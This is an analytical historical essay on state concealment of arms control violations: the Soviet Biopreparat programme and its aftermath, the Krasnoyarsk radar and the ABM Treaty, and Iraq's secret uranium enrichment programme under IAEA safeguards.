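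His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took part in the concealment more directly. Two days after Zaikov's letter, Baker joined him on a sightseeing trip to the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the military's virus weapons laboratories. In the car Baker handed him a paper on the Soviet programme. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's answer, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that "lying is always unproductive."

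American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Gorbachev's protection of this programme is odd, because in the same period he was giving up much of the Soviet Union's conventional and nuclear strength in treaties that his generals disliked. Leitenberg points to his political weakness. Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, food shortages and the Baltic republics' demands for independence, and he had come to depend on hardliners in the military and the KGB. Washington and London did not want to weaken him further, and they kept their complaint private. Although they had detected the violation, for more than a year they did little beyond asking him to stop.

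### The visits of 1991

Gorbachev eventually invited American and British experts to see Biopreparat. Diplomats first had to agree on which sites the team would visit and for how long, how many experts would take part, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. Kelly regrets that these long negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik had known well.

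At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials used quarantine rules as a pretext to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, which no longer occurred in nature. Senior officials contradicted them but could not properly explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were for grinding salt.

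The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. Kelly acknowledges that the visits never produced a "smoking gun", but everything the experts saw fitted Pasechnik's account. He had told them where to look and what each room was for, so they could compare the official explanations with his. A team without that knowledge might have believed it was touring a secretive drug company.

Alibekov had helped receive the visitors. In 1992 he left for the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors before and during the visits. As deputy director he had a broader view of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, who had run a single institute. His testimony still needs some care, because he later described plans to put biological weapons on long-range missiles and Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

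The Soviet Union wanted return visits, and in December 1991 a Soviet team inspected four American sites. Three had belonged to the offensive programme that Nixon closed. The team saw dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict equipment for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. Kelly regards the claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western concerns. It was also a foreseeable result of mutual inspection, because the remains of a lawful past programme can look much like preparations for a future one.

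### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral process

Russia's first admission was cautious. In January 1992, shortly before visiting Washington, President Boris Yeltsin spoke of "a lag in implementing" the convention. The United States had pressed him for a public statement and had some leverage, because the Senate had made aid for dismantling Soviet strategic weapons conditional on the U.S. president certifying that Moscow was committed to moving toward compliance with its arms control agreements.

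In April Yeltsin issued a decree against any work that broke the convention. He appointed General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, to lead the committee that would carry it out. That September Kuntsevich conceded that there had been clear violations and that remnants of the offensive programmes had survived until 1991, but said Russia had no stockpiles to destroy. The American government concluded in January 1993 that the violation had lasted until at least March 1992 and had included stockpiling. Yeltsin also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but most of them stayed in their posts.

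After defectors provided more information, the British and American governments protested to Russia again in August 1992. The three countries met in Moscow in September and issued a joint statement that began the Trilateral process. Russia declared that it had ended offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. It also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent, although in February Yeltsin and his military adviser had promised to stop funding weapons research altogether.

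The first joint activity, in November 1992, was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. The observers were deeply frustrated by both the inquiry and the work they saw.

Experts visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Three of them, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, contained signs of a weapons programme after 1975, including large-scale production areas in hardened buildings and space for lines to fill weapons. The two sides also argued about the boundaries of these three sites. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, and the Russian hosts would let the experts into a neighbouring building only if they gave up a visit elsewhere.

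Russian teams visited three American sites and one British one in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and consented only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The drug industry remained hostile, which Kelly counts as one reason the United States in 2001 rejected a plan to add verification to the convention. The visit to the British company, Evans Medical, went better. Government advisers helped the company give the Russians the access they wanted and show that it had never made weapons.

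The defence ministry's laboratories were the most important sites, and Western experts never gained access to them. Talks in 1994 stalled over procedure, including a two-day limit on visits, the boundaries of sites and the definition of a military facility. The United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own past programmes, but the account Russia presented of its programme later that year fell well short of what they had expected. At a summit in May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites that August, but a year later no visit had taken place.

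Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for deliberately making the process fail, and Yeltsin for losing interest. Kelly blames a lack of resolve on all sides, and writes that the process ended with a Russian letter to the American secretary of state in April 1996 that nobody answered. Leitenberg better explains why the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, since only Russia could have opened them. Kelly's account helps explain why Russia faced so few consequences for refusing. Washington had many other matters to settle with Moscow and was more likely to settle them.

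American and European aid helped convert the civilian sites of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to other work, and the donors gained regular access to them. Leitenberg thinks this gave real assurance that the sites had moved to legitimate research and commerce. Outsiders learned more from paying for the conversion than they had from two-day inspections, but only at sites that the Russian military was willing to give up.

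### Explanations of the Soviet decision

The Soviet leaders may have made this decision because they believed the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, without the knowledge of the rest of the government, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year. If the Central Committee believed the story and thought it was matching an American violation, its decision is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union was ready to cheat a partner it believed to be honest.

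Leitenberg calls the disinformation campaign "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He relies mainly on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. He also notes that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American work. The Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the disinformation, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and he accepts that they provide no evidence either way. His conclusion is the best available judgement, although records from 1971 could still overturn it. Soviet officials certainly found the idea of a secret American programme useful, and told scientists at the military institutes, without offering evidence, that the Americans were doing the same thing.

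Scientists' ambition is a more solid explanation. In 1971 several leading biologists sent the Central Committee a memorandum promising that molecular genetics could achieve what traditional selection of germs had not. They wanted money for their field, and a weapons programme was a good way to get it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) also attributes the expansion to the new biotechnologies. The defence ministry was less enthusiastic and partly continued with the older methods. As in the whaling industry, people inside the system stood to gain from the forbidden activity.

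The scientists still had to persuade the political leadership, and the timing helped them. The United States was destroying its biological weapons, so the Soviet Union could hope to become the only superpower that had any. The risk of getting caught must also have looked small, because there were no inspectors. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the decision as simple deception.

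Leitenberg could not establish against whom the leaders meant to use the weapons, or in what circumstances. Weapons that could not reach the main enemy's territory suggest that the programme grew without much of a plan. The mobilisation plants suggest the opposite, because research alone would not require the capacity to make thousands of tonnes of agent. Perhaps different parts of the government had different aims, and so few people knew about the whole programme that nobody had to reconcile them.

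### Russia's compliance today

American judgements of Russia have hardened since the Trilateral process ended, although outsiders have gained no access to the military laboratories. In January 1993 the United States said the programme's status was unclear. In 1996 the Pentagon thought Russia might be keeping the ability to produce biological agents. In April 2021 the State Department stated outright for the first time in its annual report that Russia maintained an offensive programme, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The article adds that Washington did not formally raise its concerns within the convention.

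The U.S. State Department (2025) repeated the finding in April 2025, assessing that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. Its public evidence is mainly of secrecy and construction. Russia is renovating the military virus institute at Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The department also complains that Russia has never revealed its defence ministry sites in its annual returns, although the Soviet Union listed five military laboratories in 1987.

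These facts are compatible with a continuing weapons programme, but also with a government hiding an embarrassing past while it modernises its defensive laboratories. The stronger claim about present capability presumably relies on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. In 2014 Leitenberg thought there was no way of knowing whether the three main military institutes were still doing offensive work, and they have not opened to outsiders since.

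Russia's own statements have added to the suspicion. In 2012 the defence minister told Vladimir Putin that his ministry was preparing a plan to develop weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) report that the government deleted the remark from the public transcript after it caused concern in Russia and abroad. A recent death has raised questions similar to those about Sverdlovsk. In October 2026 Russia denied that a worker at one of its plague laboratories had died of plague after an accident, while the World Health Organization was still asking what had caused her pneumonia (Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*). Nobody has shown any link between her death and weapons.

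In its annual returns under the convention, Russia states that it has "nothing new to declare". According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Putin has gone back to denying that the Soviet programme existed, which would reverse Yeltsin's admission. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure for the first time and asked the UN Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The three opponents, the United States, Britain and France, could each have vetoed the proposal, but it would have failed anyway because it needed nine votes in favour.

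Russia renewed the charge in June 2026, after the US Director of National Intelligence released documents about US-funded laboratories overseas. Its defence ministry said the documents supported its case, citing a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases (Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026)). The map does not establish a violation, because public health laboratories study the same diseases.

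In September Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, questioned the military-biological activities of several states abroad and called for a mechanism under the convention to review scientific advances and check relevant research, according to Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026). He would be more persuasive if Russia opened its own military institutes. In October a Russian diplomat told a committee of the UN General Assembly that Russia was still waiting for the United States to answer its questions about Ukraine, according to RT's *МИД* (2026).

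## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the ABM Treaty, 1983 to 1990

While Soviet officials were denying that their country had biological weapons, they were defending a huge radar in Siberia that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The radar was harder to hide than a biological weapons plant, which could pass as a drug factory. Its taller building was designed to rise 86 metres, and American satellites could photograph it in clear weather. According to former Soviet officials, the planners expected the United States to find it.

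The radar is therefore only partly a case of covert defection, because the Soviet Union concealed the radar's purpose but not the buildings. Soviet officials claimed that it fell under the treaty's exemption for radars that track objects in space, and outsiders could check that claim against the position and shape of the buildings.

### Why early-warning radars had to face outward

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty barred each party from deploying new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar deep inland could track warheads over national territory and pass their positions to the radars that guide interceptors.

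By keeping large radars out of each country's interior, the rule also let each side expect years of warning before the other had a nationwide missile defence. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze and Timbie recalled that both sides had recognised in 1972 that large radars take longer to build than any other part of such a defence. Satellites can detect a radar during the years it is under construction, though they cannot count interceptors stored in a factory. Building an inland radar shortened the warning even before the radar was finished, so the American government treated the start of construction as the violation.

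In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) doubt that the ABM Treaty did much for American security. They write that the American negotiators wanted tighter rules on large radars and advance notice of new ones, but got neither.

### How the Soviet Union chose the site

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that in September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan for new early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk. The Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to cover a gap in the existing network on the north-eastern approach. The gap was not very dangerous, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. These could not destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a surprise first strike.

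The planners first considered Norilsk, in the Siberian Arctic, where the radar would have complied with the treaty. Builders there would have had to work on permafrost without the necessary road and rail links, and the inland site was cheaper and easier to supply. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who say that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swayed the decision and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". The Politburo approved the choice. Former officials say the government knew the site would break the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a technicality.

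Soviet officials had an obvious interest in making the decision look careless rather than aggressive. But the CIA had independently reached much the same explanation in June 1986, in a report that stayed secret until 2000. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, writes that the agency correctly identified the gap in coverage and the reasons for the location, which were cost and access to transport.

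### Detection and the spacecraft explanation

American analysts identified the radar in July 1983, near the village of Abalakovo. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimates, by comparison with similar radars, that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (March 1985) attributes the delay in finding it to cloud and the long Arctic night. The analysts expected the exterior to be complete by 1986, so the United States found the radar well before it could operate, but it had lost at least two years of the warning that Article VI(b) was supposed to provide.

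The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, to the south, and its antennas faced north-east across eastern Siberia. The ABM Treaty prohibited both this location and this orientation for an early-warning radar.

The design also suggested early warning. The antenna faces were tilted 20 degrees, like those of every other Soviet early-warning radar the analysts could measure. Soviet radars meant mainly to track satellites combined faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to follow an object across the sky. The battle-management radars near Moscow, which track warheads until guidance radars can take over, had faces at 25 degrees.

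Later in 1983, General Richard Ellis, the American delegate to the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track crewed Soviet spacecraft and help check how countries were using outer space. Ellis replied that the radar was in the wrong place to observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and that it closely resembled radars the Soviet side had itself identified as early-warning radars, according to a secret American report described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985).

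The Soviet delegation also argued that nobody could judge the radar's compliance until it began operating. According to Podvig and Woolf, the delegation suggested defining the country's "periphery" to include Krasnoyarsk. It would not have needed this definition if the radar were for tracking spacecraft.

### Whether the radar could guide a missile defence

American government agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, described such radars as the foundation of any territorial defence. Defence Department officials thought the radar was ideally placed to work with other radars in directing interceptors. Twenty senators made the same case in a 1988 letter to President Reagan. They said the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning by building inland, which made little sense if the radar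 was meant for early warning. They also estimated that it was about ten times as powerful as each radar in a nationwide defence that the United States had planned in 1969.

Cost is a simpler explanation for the lost minutes of warning. If the gap in radar coverage exposed the Soviet Union only to missiles poorly suited to a first strike, the planners could accept a shorter warning in return for a cheaper site.

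The CIA was more cautious than the Pentagon. Robert Gates, its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress in writing that large fixed radars were vulnerable to direct attack and to "nuclear blackout", the disruption of radar signals by nuclear explosions. A missile defence that depended on a few of them might not be worth having. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) also reports that the agency's analysts disagreed about the radar's suitability and that Gates remained concerned about a wider Soviet defence. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin said the radar could supply tracking data to a missile defence, but this did not prove that the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide one.

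The Soviet Union was studying wider missile defences. According to Podvig (2013), the government had approved work in 1978 on two successors to the Moscow system, one to protect the Moscow industrial region and the other major administrative centres and military sites. In July 1985 it approved a larger research programme meant to provide the technical basis for a multi-layered defence by 1995, but made no commitment to deploy one. Work on the successors slowed from 1987, when new estimates showed that such systems could do less than their supporters had hoped.

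American officials were therefore right that Moscow was interested in missile defence, but the radar is poor evidence that it planned to deploy a missile defence system. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar was unsuitable for battle management and could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory. The violation was far from militarily significant. In 1985 even Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

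### What Soviet officials conceded in private

Early in the dispute, the Federation of American Scientists thought the answer depended on how one interpreted Soviet intent. It saw only "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose". The radar was vulnerable, but there was little dispute about its purpose inside the Soviet government.

In November 1986 Gates repeated the charge about the radar in a speech. Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, went through the speech point by point for his superiors. In a note dated 24 December, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty", because its antenna faced into the country to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He added that the Americans disputed numerous Soviet explanations about monitoring space. Soviet leaders did not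 publicly admit the violation for almost three more years.

In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take three members of the US Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, to the site. This was surprising because that February the Central Committee had refused to let him show Americans a secret laser test site, after its staff warned that the visitors would see how old the equipment was. At Krasnoyarsk the group took more than 1,000 photographs, and nobody tried to stop them.

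The visitors concluded that the radar was an unfinished early-warning station, poorly suited both to tracking spacecraft and to directing a missile defence. They also thought it was too incomplete to be a violation yet, which overlooked the treaty's concern with construction time. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the tour, said the construction looked shoddy. The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" but no substitute for effective verification (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Still, the visit gave both governments a public technical assessment to use in their arguments. Soviet delegates to the consultative commission eventually had to concede that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space.

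On 23 October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop building the radar for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantling it.

### The countercharge over Thule and Fylingdales

Soviet officials, in turn, objected to the new phased-array radars the United States was putting at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside American territory. On 21 November 1987 six senior officials set out how to use this objection in the negotiations in a memo, which the National Security Archive has published as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The signatories included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and two men who later helped conceal the biological weapons programme, Dmitri Yazov and Lev Zaikov.

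The United States replied that it was only modernising early-warning radars that predated the treaty. Article VI(b) applied to radars deployed "in the future", so the old ones could stay. But a new phased array is arguably a new radar, even on an old site, and Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. The American case is stronger when judged by the rule's purpose. Radars in Greenland and England watch the approaches to the United States, so they seem less useful than an inland radar for following warheads over American soil. Soviet officials, however, argued that the new radars had similar characteristics to those used for missile defence.

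Since October 1985 Soviet negotiators had offered versions of the same bargain, in which both sides would stop work on the disputed radars and drop their complaints. By November 1987 the terms favoured Moscow, because the Thule radar was already operating and the one at Krasnoyarsk had never worked. The memo also suggests that its signatories knew their position was weak, since they dismissed all the "other" American accusations as biased and untrue but did not say this about Krasnoyarsk. As a last resort, they were prepared to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

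### The failed treaty review of 1988

Gorbachev made a similar offer around the time of the Moscow summit in May 1988, but it would have left the radar's buildings standing. Reagan refused to promise that the United States would remain in the treaty while the Soviet Union was violating it.

The administration then considered declaring a "material breach", a violation serious enough under international law to let the other party suspend a treaty. In July, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, sent him the arguments on both sides in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. Supporters said that if the government would not use the term for such a clear violation, later administrations would have little hope of acting on more doubtful ones. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. They argued that declaring a material breach and then doing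 nothing could look weak and might provoke Congress to pass laws keeping the United States within the treaty's limits.

The two countries reviewed the treaty in Geneva from 24 to 31 August and did not resolve the dispute. In the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), Washington said that it could not conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a planned agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar existed. It also said that it would have to consider declaring a material breach, but it never declared one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the following months quotes Reagan's diary for 18 January 1989, two days before he left office: "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach.'"

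In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international centre for peaceful space research. The site was remote and inhospitable, and conversion would not have satisfied the Americans. Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz that both antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, although the power supply and support buildings might stay. If the main structures had stayed, the Soviet Union could have installed new equipment and had a working radar sooner than the treaty's negotiators had intended.

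### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan had announced his own plan for a nationwide missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, four months before analysts found the radar. Such a defence was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. Podvig and Woolf point out that the Soviet violation helped the administration answer SDI's opponents. American officials travelled to allied capitals to brief governments on SDI and Soviet violations together. The allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the claim that Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence.

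The administration was demanding strict compliance with the ABM Treaty while rejecting its premise that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. Its instructions for the 1988 review, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, barred American delegates from accepting any wording that called mutual vulnerability a workable long-term solution. The administration's rejection of this premise helps explain why a radar of doubtful military value received so much attention, but it does not make the charge about Krasnoyarsk false. Many experts who opposed the administration's arms control policy agreed with the charge.

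The radar also weakened the Soviet campaign against SDI, because Moscow was breaking the same treaty it was asking Washington to respect. By 1987, according to Podvig, Soviet planners had worked out fairly cheap ways to defeat an American missile defence, such as decoys and missiles with a shorter boost phase. This made the leadership confident enough to pursue nuclear cuts without first securing limits on SDI. It probably also made the ten-year promise that Soviet negotiators had been seeking in exchange for the radar less valuable.

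### The admission and the demolition

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met the new secretary of state, James Baker, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He told Baker that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had built it at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money. He said the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. Gorbachev made the same promise, without conditions, in a letter to President George Bush that month.

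The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls this a "dubious claim", because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memo two years earlier. Koch and colleagues also find it unbelievable, since Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had seldom, if ever, used the spacecraft story in their private talks with the Americans.

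Koch and colleagues credit the outcome mostly to American firmness. For six years the United States insisted that the radar be dismantled and refused every substitute. But the demand hardly changed in that time, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union gave way in 1989 and not in 1985. The United States also imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past commitments "an essential prerequisite" for new arms agreements, and nine months later he signed a treaty with Gorbachev on intermediate-range missiles.

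START gave the United States more leverage. American officials reportedly told their Soviet counterparts that Senate support would be hard to win while the Krasnoyarsk dispute continued. Gorbachev wanted START, better relations with the West and lower military spending, none of which had been a priority for his predecessors. The United States would not settle the dispute unless he gave up the whole radar, and these aims gave him a reason to do so.

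The radar was unfinished, of limited use and already notorious, and giving it up removed an obstacle to a treaty Gorbachev wanted. He had not simply decided to be honest about past violations, since he was still denying the biological weapons programme in 1990. Admitting to Biopreparat would have exposed a much larger secret, and the American and British governments were complaining about it only in private.

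The demolition was slow. American officials saw the first evidence of it in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. In April 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained into a furniture factory, and by February 1993 demolition had reduced the receiver building from 19 storeys to five. The rule about the periphery lapsed when the ABM Treaty ended in 2002. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2017) reported that Russia was by then testing a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, in the same district. The choice of location is further evidence that the area was a convenient place for an early-warning radar.

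## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme under safeguards, 1981 to 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and accepted regular visits by outside inspectors, which the Soviet Union long refused for its biological institutes. The IAEA sent inspectors twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south of Baghdad, to check Iraq's declared nuclear material. From 1982, Iraqi scientists working in other buildings on the same site were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

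### What inspectors checked at Tuwaitha

The inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Their main task was to account for the reactor fuel. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) defends the agency against the charge that it should have noticed more, because safeguards applied to declared material and not to facilities. Inspectors had no routine reason to enter a building where Iraq had declared no material, even one beside a reactor.

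Iraqi staff also made sure that the inspectors saw little else. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, the IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that escorts took his colleagues to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid the rest. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, an American non-profit, Khidir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, said that the escorts followed routes chosen to avoid the secret buildings and that staff rehearsed their answers for days. Several people who knew Hamza or his work have accused him of exaggerating, but Perricos describes much the same arrangement. Iraq also knew the agency's procedures well, because one of its physicists had served as an IAEA inspector.

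The IAEA's inspectors were doing the limited job that governments had given them. The agency had the authority to request special inspections of other places but had never used it in any country. No party to the treaty had asked it to do so in Iraq or given it evidence that would justify a request. Davis and Kay add that the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so they would probably have rejected such evidence.

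Inspectors also missed a small violation inside the declared facilities. Iraq secretly made uranium fuel elements, irradiated them in its Soviet-built reactor and extracted about three grams of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb in place of enriched uranium. It obtained another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* says that operators irradiated the secret fuel in separate periods to keep inspectors from finding it in the reactor. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, so six grams was far too little, but the work gave Iraqi chemists practice in separating it.

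### The Osirak strike and the turn to secrecy

Iraq had probably planned at first to use plutonium for a bomb. In 1976 it bought a large research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons, which Iraq denied.

Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraq first tried to buy a replacement reactor but could not. Late in 1981 it formally decided to enrich uranium in secret. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jaffar, whom the government had imprisoned in 1979, returned to lead the work. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Jaffar persuaded Saddam Hussein to stay in the NPT by arguing that withdrawal would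 reveal Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he reportedly said. Staying in also helped Iraq because IAEA inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, and other governments could conclude that the danger had passed.

Scholars disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter argues that it did not, and that it may have brought one closer. Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce about one kilogram a year, Israel estimated about eight, and Iraq's own scientists expected two. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and diverting enough material for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times. If the French had noticed, they could have stopped supplying fuel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew after the strike from 400 scientists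 and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

In Reiter's summary, Jeremy Tamsett argues that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because the strike on Osirak forced it to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which turned out to be too difficult. Reiter replies that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems in designing the weapon itself, such as shaping the explosives around the core. They would have faced most of these problems with plutonium too, so an intact Osirak would probably not have given Iraq a bomb by then.

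Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the strike set off a new covert weapons programme but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. Some evidence suggests that Iraq's interest in enrichment began before the strike. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, describe an Iraqi engineer's visit in 1979 to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where he asked how staff had built a very large magnet. Gsponer, who worked there, concluded that Iraq wanted such magnets to enrich uranium. Albright also finds that Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before the strike. But studying enrichment is a much smaller commitment than employing thousands of people to do it, and Jaffar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an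 obvious interest in blaming Israel, although the growth in staff and funding after 1981 supports his claim.

Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict therefore fits the evidence best. The strike also makes it harder to explain why Iraq hid its programme. After 1981 its leaders expected Israel to bomb any important nuclear site it could find, so they would have had a strong reason for secrecy even if Iraq had never joined the NPT.

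### A method that analysts thought obsolete

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Iraq wanted uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in machines called calutrons. A calutron charges uranium atoms and sends them in a beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so separate collectors can catch the two.

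The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to another process and declassified much of the technology. Iraqi engineers could therefore start from published American work. Most of the equipment was also missing from international export control lists. Iraq disguised orders that might have attracted attention. European foundries cast the iron cores for the magnets in a crude shape that did not reveal their purpose, and Iraqi workshops machined them to their final form.

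Intelligence agencies did not look for calutrons because they assumed nobody would use such an outdated method. They also thought a calutron plant would be so large, and use so much electricity, that they would detect it early. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and also blame the IAEA and independent experts. In their view, analysts had judged the method by its performance in the 1940s and ignored what modern computer controls could add. Thorne makes a similar point and adds that a government that wants a bomb may not care whether the process is economical.

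A few people had seen the possibility. Gsponer, who had left CERN, warned about electromagnetic separation in a paper for the 1980 NPT review conference and named Iraq. Erkman and colleagues suggest that Western governments let the Iraqi programme continue because it was useful to their foreign policy. The neglected warnings are weak evidence for this claim, since officials who believed electromagnetic separation was obsolete would have had little reason to act on them. Davis and Kay make the milder suggestion that Washington's support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have made the programme easier to overlook.

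Iraq designed its production plant to look unimportant. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to put up the buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Power lines ran underground to hide how much electricity the plant used. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of outer fences, but inspectors later learned that it lay inside a large military exclusion zone. Iraqi builders used the same plans, with small changes, for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive.

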